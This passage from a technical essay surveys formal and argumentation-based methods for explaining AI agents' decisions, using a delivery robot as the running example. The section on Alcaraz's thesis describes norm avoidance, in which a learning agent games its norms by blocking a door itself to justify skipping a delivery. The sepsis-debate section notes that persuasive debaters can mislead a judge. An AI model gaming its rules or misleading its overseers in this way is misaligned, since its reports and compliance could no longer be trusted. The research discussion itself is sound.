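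Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026), in *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity*, ran this algorithm on a neural network that predicts whether people in technology jobs seek mental health treatment. The network receives 19 yes-or-no facts from a survey. For one person, the algorithm deleted all but eight, including a family history of mental illness and being comfortable discussing mental health with colleagues. The network will make the same prediction for anyone who shares those eight facts. This doesn't guarantee that the person will do what the network predicts, since its predictions are right only 74 percent of the time.

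The algorithm is useful even for models that people can read. Marques-Silva points out that explanations taken directly from decision trees can contain a lot of redundant information. Suppose someone writes the robot's rule as a tree that checks the battery, then the parcel, then the door. In state 2, the path through the tree is "low, urgent, blocked", which suggests that the urgent parcel contributed to the decision. But the robot would have recharged with any parcel, so the algorithm deletes "urgent" from the explanation.

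Deletion also handles Salmon's counterexample to Hempel, in which a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills occasionally fail in women, so taking them does not guarantee that a person will avoid pregnancy. The only sufficient reason he does not become pregnant is that he is a man.

### How the two kinds of set determine each other

Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every decision-changing set. Otherwise, changing the features in the decision-changing set could produce a different action while the reason stayed fixed, so the reason would not be sufficient. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal feature sets that overlap with every decision-changing set, and vice versa.

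This works in both directions for state 1, whose decision-changing sets are {battery} and {parcel, door}. Any set that intersects both must contain the battery and either the parcel or the door, which gives the two sufficient reasons, {battery, parcel} and {battery, door}. Conversely, any set that intersects both sufficient reasons must contain either the battery or both the parcel and the door, which gives the decision-changing sets again.

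This duality is useful because decision-changing sets are often easier to find than sufficient reasons. A program can collect all the decision-changing sets and compute the smallest set that intersects each of them, which is the smallest sufficient reason.

It also makes a test for discrimination easier to interpret. Sonna and colleagues call a decision biased if every sufficient reason for it includes a protected attribute, a definition from the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche. By this standard, 393 of the network's 1,257 predictions were biased with respect to gender. By the duality, a feature belongs to every sufficient reason exactly when changing that feature alone can change the decision. The test therefore gives the same result as switching each person's gender in the data and running the network again. A decision passes if even one of its sufficient reasons omits gender, and the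 test does not detect other features that stand in for gender.

### Explanations drawn from a sample

The robot has only eight states, so a program can check them all. The survey's 19 features already allow 524,288 combinations. A solver can reason about these without listing each one, but it requires access to the model's internal workings. Some methods therefore use a sample of cases. They treat a set of facts as sufficient if every sampled case that shares those facts received the same decision.

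Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, ask what such methods can promise. Three of the properties they consider are especially important here:

- Success means that every decision in the sample has at least one explanation.
- Irreducibility means that no explanation contains a superfluous fact. If one removes any fact, what remains also fits a sampled case that received a different decision.
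- Coherence means that explanations of two different decisions never both apply to the same state, whether or not the sample contains that state.

*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) illustrates coherence with a program that separates mammals from other animals. The program might explain that mice are mammals because they feed their young milk, and that eagles are not because they lay eggs. A platypus does both, so the two explanations imply opposite answers about it.

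Sufficient reasons that hold across all possible states never conflict in this way. If reasons for two different actions applied to the same state, the policy would have to take both actions. Conflicts can occur when the reasons are only known to hold for a sample of states.

Suppose we have recorded the robot in six of its eight states, all except the two with both a low battery and an urgent parcel. In this record the robot recharges whenever the battery is low, so "low" seems enough for recharging. It delivers whenever the parcel is urgent, so "urgent" seems enough for delivering. If the robot then has a low battery, an urgent parcel and a clear door, both explanations apply.

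A method could avoid this particular conflict by choosing differently. In the same record a full battery is also enough for delivering, and no battery is both low and full. But Amgoud and colleagues prove that good choices cannot always help. No method that works from samples can guarantee success, irreducibility and coherence for every sample, as long as its explanations consist of facts that are true of the case in question. Their proof uses three cases with three different decisions. The robot provides another with two actions, if the sample consists of these four states:

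| Battery | Parcel | Door | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | urgent | blocked | recharge |
| low | not urgent | clear | recharge |
| low | urgent | clear | deliver |
| full | not urgent | clear | deliver |

The only irreducible explanation for the recharge in the top row is "blocked", because the robot delivered in the third row with the same battery level and the same kind of parcel. The only irreducible explanation for the delivery in the bottom row is "full", because the robot recharged in the second row with the same kind of parcel and a clear door. Success requires the method to give both explanations. They explain different decisions, but both apply to a robot with a full battery and a blocked door, so the method is not coherent.

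Amgoud and colleagues would give up irreducibility. Success is worth keeping because laws entitle some people to an explanation, and coherence is worth keeping because explanations should not be wrong. This works well in the four-state sample, where adding "low" to "blocked" removes the conflict and gives the robot's true sufficient reason for recharging in state 2.

In their test on 101 zoo animals, each described by 16 features, the irreducible explanations were short. For example, an antelope is a mammal because it gives milk, and a crow is a bird because it has feathers. These two explanations are incoherent because the features allow for an animal that gives milk and has feathers, which would have to be both a mammal and a bird. A method that avoids every possible conflict needed 14 facts to explain why an antelope is a mammal, including that it has four legs and is not venomous.

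They also tried training a decision tree that matches the original classifier on all 101 animals, and explaining the tree instead. The antelope's explanation was again that it gives milk, while the crow's was that it has feathers and does not give milk. These explanations are short and cannot both apply to the same animal. But the guarantee now applies to the tree, which may classify animals outside the sample differently from the original classifier.

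### Sequences of decisions

The explanations so far take the state as given, but an agent's actions affect its later states. Bassan and colleagues extend sufficient reasons to a run of k steps. The explanation becomes a list of feature sets, E₁ to Eₖ, one for each step. It is sufficient if the agent takes the original actions in every possible run that agrees with the original on E₁ at the first step, on E₂ at the second, and so on. A possible run is one in which each state can follow from the previous state and action.

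Suppose the robot recharges in state 1, an urgent parcel arrives, and it recharges again in state 2. Explaining each step separately might mean citing the low battery and the blocked door twice, for a total of four facts. But if one step of charging never lifts the battery out of the low range, and the door cannot clear within one step, then the two facts about the first step guarantee both actions, and the set of facts for the second step can be empty.

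Bassan and colleagues compared four strategies for finding such explanations. The first puts the whole run into a single query, which requires one copy of the network per step. The second explains each step separately and joins the results. The third works forward through the run, using what the earlier steps imply about the later ones. The fourth finds decision-changing sets, traces them backwards through the run, and computes the smallest set that intersects them all.

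They tested the strategies on neural-network agents that move around a grid with obstacles. Each state had eight features, such as the positions of the agent and its target, and each of the 931 runs had up to 14 steps. The time limit was three hours per step.

| Aim | Strategy | Average time (seconds) | Average number of facts | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No superfluous facts | Single query | 304 | 33 | 98% |
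| No superfluous facts | Separate steps | 1 | 34 | 99.9% |
| No superfluous facts | Forward | 1 | 18 | 99.7% |
| Fewest facts | Single query | 405 | 14 | 29.8% |
| Fewest facts | Separate steps | 4 | 35 | 98.3% |
| Fewest facts | Forward | 1,396 | 7 | 17.9% |
| Fewest facts | Backward | 39 | 7 | 99.7% |

Explaining each step separately is fast but can leave superfluous facts in the combined explanation. These explanations were about five times as long as the shortest ones. The averages include only solved runs, so those for strategies that solved fewer than a third of their runs are hard to compare with the others. The backward strategy solved almost all of its runs and still averaged seven facts per explanation, which is good evidence that the duality helps in practice. Bassan and colleagues report a similar pattern for TurtleBot, a wheeled robot with nine features per state.

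These are small problems. The guarantee also depends on a correct description of how one state can follow another. If the delivery robot's door could in fact clear within one step, the two-fact explanation above would no longer guarantee the second recharge.

An explanation that guarantees every action in a run does not show which actions mattered. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) starts from an outcome, such as winning a game, and scores each action by its contribution to that outcome. The score is the probability that the outcome holds a fixed number of steps after the action, minus the average of that probability across the alternative actions. Exact scores take too long to compute over many steps, so the method works backwards through short stretches of the history.

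In their example, Bob worked, shopped, watched television, napped, ate, watered the plants and read, and the outcome to explain is that he is no longer hungry. Of the last four actions, eating has the highest score. The method then looks for a sufficient reason why Bob, just before he ate, was in a good position to achieve the outcome, and finds that he was hungry and the fridge was full. This becomes the new outcome to explain. Of the four actions from working to napping, shopping has the highest score, so the explanation is that Bob went shopping and then ate.

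The sufficient reasons in this method can be weaker than a strict guarantee. The user sets a threshold, such as 90 percent, and the facts need only work in that proportion of the states that share them. The intermediate outcomes also need not be the agent's goals. For example, being hungry with a full fridge was presumably not Bob's goal when he went shopping.

### Measures that need no users

A set of facts either guarantees a decision or does not. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, proposed graded measures in July that are also meant to be independent of users. They object that most research on explaining reinforcement learning relies on user studies, which suit a particular audience and are hard to compare. Their method observes an agent's decisions, learns logical rules that approximate its policy, and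 then measures four things:

- the activation rate, which is how well the rules for an action match what the agent does;
- feature coverage, which is how much each feature contributes to the decisions;
- syntactic distance, which is how much two sets of rules differ in form;
- semantic distance, which is how much they differ in meaning.

Researchers can use the two distances to compare an agent with an earlier version of itself or with another agent. Veronese and colleagues applied the measures to a single agent, a group of cooperating agents, and agents with opposing aims. They report that the measures showed how agents learned particular actions, which the total reward did not.

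People still influence the result, because the method builds its rules from user-defined predicates. Suppose a designer defines predicates for the robot's battery and parcel but not for the door. The rule "recharge if the battery is low and the parcel is not urgent" agrees with the robot in all of its eight states except state 2. Measuring agreement would show that the rule is imperfect, but not that the missing feature is the door.

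Sufficient reasons also depend on which features someone chose to describe the state. If the robot's state were a camera image, a sufficient reason would be a set of pixel values, which could guarantee the decision without meaning much to the technician.

### Cost and length

In the worst case, the time needed to check a guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features. A single counterexample refutes a guarantee, but no known method confirms every true one quickly.

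Marques-Silva replies that such worst cases are rare in practice. Programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. For some kinds of model, including decision trees, finding one sufficient reason is fast even in the worst case. He also reports that logical explanations for random forests, which combine many decision trees, were quicker to compute than heuristic ones.

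This answers the claim that guarantees are impractical in general, but it doesn't show that they are practical for large neural networks. Amgoud and colleagues wrote in 2024 that exact methods had succeeded only on relatively small ones. Working from a sample takes much less computation, because the time to check an explanation grows only in proportion to the number of features times the number of cases. It also works for models that people can only query. However, explanations built from a sample lose coherence or irreducibility.

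Explanations that guarantee a decision can also be too long for people to use, as the 14 facts about the antelope suggest. One response is to accept a probabilistic guarantee. The robot's battery is low in state 1, and the robot recharges in three of the four low-battery states, so "the battery was low" is a sufficient explanation at a threshold of 75 percent. This explanation is shorter than either sufficient reason, and it also fits Lipton's preference for necessary causes.

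But this same explanation misled the technician. It fits both recharging and delivering, which was also the complaint about the loan explanation. Stating the percentage would have warned the technician, but only if it reflected how often a robot with a low battery recharges in the warehouse. The definition that Saulières and colleagues use counts every state equally, however often it occurs. If urgent parcels and clear doors are common, a robot with a low battery will recharge much less often than three times in four.

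### Combinations that cannot occur

A guarantee that covers every combination of features includes some that never occur. If the robot never gets an urgent parcel when its battery is low, the two states missing from the six-state record are impossible, not just unrecorded. "Low" then guarantees recharging, and adding a second fact would make the explanation longer without making it safer. The obvious fix is to require the guarantee only for states that can occur, which can also make explanations coherent. For example, if no animal both has feathers and gives milk, the short explanations for the antelope and the crow never conflict.

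Cooper and Amgoud show that this reply creates a new problem. In the warehouse just described, "urgent" guarantees delivery, but only because urgent parcels always come with a full battery, so citing the parcel explains the decision no better than the length of a shadow explains the height of a flagpole. They also show that there can be a very large number of such explanations. For example, a classifier with 21 features might decide only by the last one, which is on exactly when at least ten of the others are on. If all 21 are on, any ten of the first twenty guarantee the decision, which gives 184,756 sufficient reasons besides the one the classifier actually uses.

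Their solution is to compare the states that each explanation covers and discard an explanation if another covers all the same possible states and more. The robot's battery is full in four of its six possible states, including both with an urgent parcel, so "full" replaces "urgent". In the example with 21 features, only the last feature remains.

This solution makes explanations harder to compute and requires someone to know which combinations are impossible. If the warehouse ever gave the robot an urgent parcel while its battery was low, the explanation "low" would be wrong despite its proof.

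### Choosing among correct reasons

None of these refinements determines which of the two reasons to give in state 1. "Low and not urgent" and "low and blocked" are equally long. Each covers two states, and neither covers both of the other's states. Hempel accepted either explanation of the copper rod's lengthening, so he would have seen no problem here. The method can also give both reasons, which is easy when there are only two.

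How the agent computed its decision sometimes determines which reason to give. The door-first robot never looks at the parcel's label in state 1, so only "low and blocked" is faithful to its computation. Both reasons satisfy the definition, because it depends only on which action the policy assigns to each state. The robot with a table of learned values has no such sequence of checks, so choosing between the reasons requires considering what the listener knows or needs.

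Whoever sets the order of deletion controls which sufficient reason the algorithm returns. A bank could have the algorithm try to delete gender first every time. Its explanations would then omit gender whenever at least one sufficient reason did, and each explanation would be correct. A customer could not tell whether every other sufficient reason for the refusal included gender. Giving customers all the sufficient reasons would prevent this, but when there are thousands, the bank would still need a rule for choosing among them, and an auditor would need to see that rule.

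## Explanation as a defended argument

On one view, an explanation consists of arguments for the decision that withstand the arguments against it. For example, a dispatcher who watches the delivery robot recharge in state 2 might object that the parcel was urgent. The sufficient reason for recharging, a low battery and a blocked door, guarantees the decision but leaves out the parcel. An explanation that answers the objection more directly is that an urgent parcel normally takes priority over a low battery, but the robot could not have delivered this one through a blocked door.

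### Attack and defence

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to study how people argue and to find ways of implementing the same mechanism on computers. His argumentation framework has only two parts: a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It ignores the content of the arguments and evaluates them by their attacks alone, using three definitions:

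- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
- A set defends an argument if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

Three arguments are enough for the robot:

| Name | Argument | Arises when | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery argument | Recharge, because the battery is low | The battery is low | Nothing |
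| Parcel argument | Deliver, because the parcel is urgent | The parcel is urgent | The battery argument |
| Door argument | The robot cannot deliver, because the door is blocked | The door is blocked | The parcel argument |

All three arguments arise in state 2. The battery argument is not admissible by itself, because the parcel argument attacks it and it does not attack back. The door argument attacks the parcel argument, which does not attack back either. The battery and door arguments are admissible together, because the door argument defeats the parcel argument, the only objection to recharging.

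An admissible set can contain arguments unrelated to the one a person asked about. In *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, Fan and Toni therefore add a requirement called related admissibility. An explanation of an argument is an admissible set that contains the argument and whose members all help to defend it. A member helps if it is the argument itself, if it attacks one of the argument's attackers, or if it helps to defend another member that helps to defend the argument.

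In state 2, only the set containing the battery and door arguments meets this requirement. In state 1, the parcel can wait, so the parcel argument does not arise and the battery argument is an explanation by itself. The door is still blocked, but the door argument now has nothing to attack. Adding it would leave the set admissible, but the set would no longer be an explanation. Fan and Toni's rule removes unneeded arguments, much as the deletion algorithm removes superfluous facts.

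The rule can allow more than one explanation. Suppose that in state 2 the customer is also away, which gives another argument against trying to deliver. Either this argument or the one about the door is now enough to defend the battery argument. Fan and Toni call an explanation compact if it contains no smaller explanation, so there are two compact explanations here. Whoever gives the explanation must still decide whether to mention the door, the absent customer, or both.

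### Defended without a guarantee

The explanation in state 1 is that the battery was low. The same explanation misled the technician, because a low battery does not guarantee recharging. It leaves out that the parcel can wait, which is the only reason the battery argument has no attacker in state 1. Adding that fact gives the sufficient reason "low and not urgent". Adding the blocked door instead gives the other sufficient reason, "low and blocked", because the battery argument then has a defender if an urgent parcel arrives.

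A decision can also have a guarantee but no defended argument. Suppose the battery is full, the parcel is urgent and the door is blocked. The robot sets off to deliver, and its full battery is a sufficient reason for that decision, but the door argument defeats the only argument for delivering. The three arguments reproduce the whole policy if the robot recharges whenever the battery argument belongs to an admissible set and delivers otherwise, but in this state it delivers only by default. A designer could add the argument "deliver, because the battery is full", but would then have to decide whether a blocked door defeats it.

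Defended arguments also fail the coherence requirement if one reads them as bare facts. "Low" explains the recharge in state 1, and "urgent" explains a delivery with a low battery and a clear door. Both facts hold in state 2, where the framework resolves the conflict because the door argument defeats the parcel argument. A listener who hears only the facts cannot resolve it.

Kakas and Michael (2020), in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, regard tolerance of exceptions as an advantage for anything learned from examples. In their illustration, someone who has drawn only white beans from a bag concludes that all the beans in it are white, then draws a black one. The conclusion is now false as a universal law, but it can be kept as an argument alongside a more specific one, that small beans from this bag are black, which defeats it whenever a bean is small. If wrinkled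 beans turn out to be green, a small wrinkled bean creates a dilemma, because neither specific argument is stronger. Kakas and Michael think that a program should report such dilemmas, which show where it needs more examples or a human decision.

A dilemma like this would make an action awkward to explain. Suppose the battery and parcel arguments attacked each other, and the robot had a low battery, an urgent parcel and a clear door. Each argument would form an admissible set by itself, so there would be one explanation for recharging and another for delivering, although the robot can do only one. Sufficient reasons never support two actions in the same state. Kakas and Michael's stricter test avoids the problem by accepting a claim only if no incompatible claim has an acceptable defence.

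Whether an argument survives therefore depends on which attacks the framework's designer chose. In the robot's framework, the attack runs only from the parcel argument to the battery argument, so urgent parcels take priority. Reversing the attack would give a different policy from the same arguments.

### Arguments that decide the action

In some systems, the arguments in an explanation are also the ones that produced the action. Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019), in *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, designed agents of this kind for places where people and machines compete for space. They turned each rule in a rulebook into an argument with a test for whether it applies in the current situation. When two agents' paths cross, one claims the right of way, and they take turns attacking each other's last argument until one has no reply and gives way.

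In one of their rulebooks, an agent has right of way if it has the higher rank. An agent on a task also has right of way over one that isn't, whatever their ranks. The argument from the task attacks the argument from rank. An agent of rank 4 with no task can claim priority over an agent of rank 2, but loses if the lower-ranked agent replies that it is on a task.

Raymond and colleagues tested such explanations in a computer game with 35 students and staff. Each player steered a character across a grid shared with eight agents and had to work out who should give way from a rulebook of two, four or nine rules. Everyone played one round with hints and one without. Each hint showed two arguments from the agents' hidden dialogue, the winning one and a losing one.

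Players scored higher with hints than without them under nine rules, but lower under two, and six of the 11 people in the two-rule group said the hints were not useful. The groups were small. The experiment compared hints with no hints, so the benefit under nine rules may have come from learning who had priority, regardless of the form of the explanation.

### Arguments fitted to a learned policy

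A neural network trained by trial and error contains no arguments that an explainer could read out. *MARLeME* (Kazhdan, Shams and Liò, 2020) fits an argumentation model to such an agent from outside. The user writes arguments of the form "if this condition holds, this agent should take this action". Arguments conflict if they recommend different actions to the same agent, or the same action to different agents. Each argument has a rank, and the higher-ranked argument wins a conflict. To choose an action, the model collects the arguments whose conditions hold in the current state and follows those that survive these conflicts.

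Only the arguments' ranks come from the trained agent. A program goes through a record of the agent's decisions. Whenever an argument recommended the action the agent took, the program gives it a point against each applicable argument that recommended something else. It then discards comparisons with few points and sorts the arguments into one order. If the record doesn't determine the order, the program uses a default that the user supplies.

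Kazhdan and colleagues tried this on a simulated football task in which three learning agents try to take the ball from four opponents. The arguments came from earlier research on the game. One of them, that the player closest to the ball holder should tackle, ranked highest for all three agents. The next-ranked arguments differed between agents, which suggested that the agents had specialised in marking different opponents.

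The models matched the three agents on 86, 68 and 84 percent of decisions. On a simpler task, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the match was 93 percent. For this task, the researchers divided position and velocity into 20 ranges each and generated 1,200 arguments, one for each combination of position range, velocity range and one of three actions, instead of writing strategic arguments.

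In about a third of cases, the model for the agent with the 68 percent match defends an action that the agent did not take. Even when the actions match, the reason can be wrong. For the delivery robot, a user might supply the battery and parcel arguments but forget the door. If the battery argument ranks higher, the model selects recharging in state 2, as the robot does, and the explanation is that low batteries take priority over urgent parcels. The robot actually puts urgent parcels first, as its behavior shows when the door is clear. The model still matches the robot's action in seven of its eight states.

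Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), uses arguments while the agent is learning. Like Pinocchio, the agent will do anything that brings a reward, and a group of advisors acts as its Jiminy Cricket. The advisors represent people with different interests and use argumentation to decide whether a norm applies in the current state. One argument may suspend a norm, and another may reinstate it as an exception to the exception. The delivery robot's three arguments have this structure. Writing every exception by hand would limit the method to small problems, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts the arguments and the attacks between them from data.

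Here the arguments help cause the agent's behaviour, because the advisors supervise its learning. But the arguments directly explain why a norm applied, rather than why the agent complied with it. The agent also learns from other rewards, so it may sometimes comply because doing so also earns the most reward.

Alcaraz also investigates norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms. For example, a robot that must deliver urgent parcels unless the door is blocked might learn to push a trolley in front of the door. Its argument for recharging instead would hold up against every objection in the framework, but the explanation would still be badly misleading because it would leave out that the robot had blocked the door itself.

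### Arguing before a judge

Another approach rewards an agent for decisions that can be defended in a debate. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) applied it to treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using the records of 18,585 patients. Each state consists of 44 facts about a patient, and each action is one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

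In each debate, two debating agents argue for different treatments. They take turns to reveal one fact about the patient, until they have revealed six. A judge sees only those six facts and scores the two treatments. The judge is a neural network that stands in for a human. The agent that chooses treatments then learns from a mixed reward:

reward = (1 − λ) × medical reward + λ × debate reward

The medical reward depends mainly on whether the patient survives. The debate reward is positive when the judge prefers the agent's treatment to that of a baseline agent trained only on the medical reward. A number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two rewards. Sukovic and Radanovic found that the judge strongly favoured the treatments chosen by agents trained with the debate reward, and that these agents' estimated medical performance was only slightly lower.

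They also measured how well the judge could pick the better of two treatments, depending on who had selected the six facts:

| How the facts were selected | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 65% |
| The six facts with the highest SHAP scores | About 70% |
| By a trained agent arguing for the better treatment | Near 90% |
| Three by an agent trained in debate, three by an adversary | About 85% |
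| Three by an agent trained alone, three by an adversary | 38% |

The treatment the patient's clinician had prescribed was assumed to be the "better" one, and the alternative was chosen at random. No human judged any of the debates.

The rise from 65 to nearly 90 percent is limited evidence, because the agent was arguing for the right answer and an agent that could persuade the judge of anything would produce the same rise. When the adversary argued for the wrong treatment against the agent trained alone, the judge's accuracy fell below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The 85 percent figure is better evidence because both sides took part and the better treatment usually won.

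That result resembles Dung's defence, in that the evidence held up after an opponent replied. Dung's definition is more demanding, because an admissible set must answer every attack in the framework, while the debaters faced one trained adversary that could reveal three facts. But his definition requires a list of the arguments and attacks, which nobody has for sepsis.

### Trading arguments until both sides agree

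Unlike the judge in these debates, who never replies, the person who receives the explanation in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) can argue back. The machine and the person each have a private graph of arguments, in which arguments can support or attack one another. Every argument starts with a weight between 0 and 1, which its supporters raise and its attackers lower. The two sides take turns sharing arguments, and each decides how much weight to give the arguments it receives. The exchange succeeds when both sides give the disputed claim a weight on the same side of 0.5.

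Rago and colleagues give a numerical example with lettered arguments, which we can picture as a machine and a person disagreeing about a film. The machine rates it 0.336 and the person rates it 0.712. Both know that the acting is stiff and the plot is clever.

1. The machine adds that a critic disliked the lead actor, which supports the complaint about the acting. The person gives this a weight of only 0.2, and the person's rating falls to 0.648. Had the person given it full weight, the rating would have fallen to 0.432 and the two would have agreed.
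2. The person could reply that the stiff acting is deliberate, an argument to which the person gives a weight of 0.6. If the machine gives it the same weight, the machine's rating rises to 0.42, and they still disagree.
3. The person could instead reply that the script won a prize, which has a weight of only 0.5. This strengthens the point about the plot and raises the machine's rating to 0.546, so they agree.

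The stronger argument is less effective here. A speaker does better by estimating how each argument would change the overall rating than by picking the one with the highest weight.

Rago and colleagues then simulated 1,000 exchanges for each of several kinds of machine. The simulated people gave the machine's arguments a reduced weight, to imitate the human tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. When the machine presented up to four arguments at once and the person did not reply, 8.6 percent of exchanges ended in agreement. Real exchanges did better:

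| How the machine chose its next argument | Weight it gave to the person's arguments | Exchanges ending in agreement | Share of these in which the person adopted the machine's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% |
| Strongest | 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| Strongest | 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% |
| Largest expected effect | 0.5 | 48.4% | 41.5% |

The machine that reached agreement most often did so mainly by giving in. Giving in may be welcome if the person knows better, and the machine might then decide differently next time, but it doesn't explain the original decision. If a person persuades the delivery robot that it should have delivered in state 2, the person still doesn't know why it recharged. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of how well an explanation accounts for what the agent did, although it is a sensible goal for settling a dispute.

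### Closeness to human reasoning

Supporters of argument-based explanation often claim that arguments suit people better than proofs do. Kakas and Michael write that decades of research in cognitive science and philosophy have confirmed that argumentation is primary in human reasoning. Raymond and colleagues argue more specifically that people draw conclusions from incomplete information and withdraw them when they learn more. Someone who hears that a robot's battery is low will expect it to recharge, but may change their mind on hearing that an urgent parcel has arrived. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds others, whereas Dung's framework easily represents such a change of mind.

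A defended argument can also address what the listener expected. In state 2, the dispatcher expected a delivery because the parcel was urgent, and the explanation addresses this by defeating the argument for delivering. Raymond and colleagues call an explanation contrastive when it includes a losing argument, and *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) proposes a method for producing contrastive explanations from any Dung-style framework. But a defended argument can include more than the listener needs. The observer who had seen the robot set off towards a blocked door on a full battery needed to hear only about the battery. Fan and Toni's rule also includes the door, because the rule depends on the attacks and not on what she already knows.

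None of this shows that people understand a machine better when it gives them arguments. People may reason by weighing arguments and still find a graph of attacks confusing, or weigh the same arguments differently. *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (Rago, Čyras and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers in the field, describes the lack of user studies supporting argumentation's presumed benefits as a crucial gap. It also cites work that questions how well formal argumentation models everyday discussions. The game with the rulebooks is a user study, but no group in it received the same information in another form. The claim about human reasoning is therefore plausible as an account of how people revise their conclusions, but largely untested for explanations.

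### Justifying an action and explaining it

Justifying an action means showing that it was a good thing to do, whereas explaining it means showing why the agent did it. Hempel's objection to Dray, that a good reason may have had no influence on the action, depends on this distinction.

Suppose the Q-learning robot never had an urgent parcel and a low battery at the same time during training. Its estimates for state 2 are then still the arbitrary numbers it started with, and the number for recharging happens to be larger. The battery and door arguments justify recharging just as well as before, but they don't explain it, since the choice depends only on those starting numbers. If the same robot drives towards a blocked door on a full battery, an engineer may be able to explain the decision fully, but nobody can justify it.

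A defended argument is therefore primarily a justification, and whether it also explains the decision depends on how the system uses it. In the game with the rulebooks, the outcome of the dialogue decides whether an agent gives way, so the winning argument is part of the cause of the agent's decision. A model fitted by MARLeME plays no part in the original agent's decisions, so its arguments can at best describe a pattern in them.

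The sepsis debates are harder to classify. The debaters choose facts that will convince the judge, and these need not be facts that influenced the treatment. SHAP scores are meant to measure such influence, so their lower result shows only that they are less persuasive to this judge. Yet an agent trained on the debate reward tends to choose treatments that debaters can defend, which helps explain why it has the policy it has. It doesn't follow that the six facts in a particular debate affected that patient's treatment. One could test this by changing those facts and checking whether the agent's choice changes, which amounts to looking for a decision-changing set among them.

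A justification is often all a person needs. A doctor who must accept or reject a recommended treatment wants to know whether it is right for the patient, and good reasons for it are useful even if the agent never used them. An engineer who wants to predict what the agent will recommend for the next patient needs the actual causes of its decisions, and someone legally contesting a decision may need both.

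Defenders of argumentation can add that a justification is easier to check than a claim about the inside of a neural network. The dispatcher can walk to the door and see that it is blocked. This is an advantage, but checking that each cited fact is true does not reveal what the speaker left out. In the sepsis experiment, every fact was true, and the agent trained alone made a convincing case when it chose all the facts itself. The case was no longer convincing once an adversary could choose half of them.

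## Definitions that include what the listener knows and decides

A sufficient reason is the same for every listener. In state 2 it is "low and blocked", although one observer needed to hear only about the door and another only about the battery. A definition can account for these differences, and a computer can still check whether an explanation meets the definition if someone first gives the computer a description of the listener.

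### Filling a gap in her knowledge

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) describe a listener by the situations she thinks possible. An explanation is, roughly, a fact that she doesn't know for certain but that would, if true, be a cause of what she is asking about. Suppose Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A listener who knows that asbestos causes the disease, but not where he worked, needs to hear that he spent years in asbestos manufacturing. If she already knows about his job but not about the effects of asbestos, she needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer.

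Their definition relies on a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that determine some of them from others. A context fixes all the background factors, which determine the value of every variable. To find out what would have happened if the door had been clear, one sets the door variable to "clear" and recalculates whatever depends on it. A fact is a cause of an outcome if changing it would change the outcome, though in some cases certain other variables must be changed first. One such case is two arsonists who each drop a match when either match alone would burn down the forest. Each match is a cause because, if the other had not been dropped, the forest would have burned only with this one.

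Let K be the set of contexts that the listener thinks possible. A fact or combination of facts X explains an outcome relative to K under four conditions:

1. The outcome occurs in every context in K, because she already knows that it happened.
2. In every context in K where X is true, X is a sufficient cause of the outcome, meaning a cause that may come with unneeded facts.
3. No part of X meets condition 2 by itself.
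4. X is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so she neither knows it already nor has ruled it out.

Surprisingly, the first condition can leave the delivery robot's decision with no explanation. Suppose a woman knows the robot's policy, knows that the battery is low and the parcel urgent, and sees the robot recharge. She can work out that the door must be blocked. Only one context remains possible for her, so nothing meets condition 4 and there is nothing left to explain. Halpern and Pearl accept this result in a similar case, where the forest burns only if both arsonists drop matches and the listener knows that nothing else could have started the fire.

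She needs an explanation only if something else could have made the robot recharge. Suppose the dispatcher can recall the robot, and a recall sends it to its charger in any state. The dispatcher didn't recall it in state 2, but the listeners don't know that.

| What the listener knows | What she thinks possible after seeing it recharge | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Battery low, parcel urgent | A blocked door, a recall, or both | The door is blocked |
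| Parcel urgent, door blocked | A low battery, a recall, or both | The battery is low |
| Parcel urgent | A recall with any battery and door, or a low battery with a blocked door | The battery is low and the door is blocked |

For the first listener, the low battery fails condition 4 because she already knows about it. The blocked door passes, and it is a cause even in the context where the dispatcher also recalled the robot, like a second arsonist's match. For the third listener, "the battery is low" isn't enough, because she thinks it's possible that the battery was low, the door was clear and the dispatcher recalled the robot. In that case the battery did not cause the recharge. Her explanation is the sufficient reason for state 2, and the other two listeners each get the part of it they don't already know.

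The four conditions do not require an explanation to be true. For example, "The dispatcher recalled it" meets all of them for all three listeners. Halpern and Pearl point out that one can easily add a requirement that the explanation hold in the actual context. A robot that explains itself should meet that requirement.

Because the definition depends on causes, it avoids the flagpole counterexample to Hempel's account. Lengthening a flagpole's shadow would not raise the pole, so the shadow cannot explain the pole's height.

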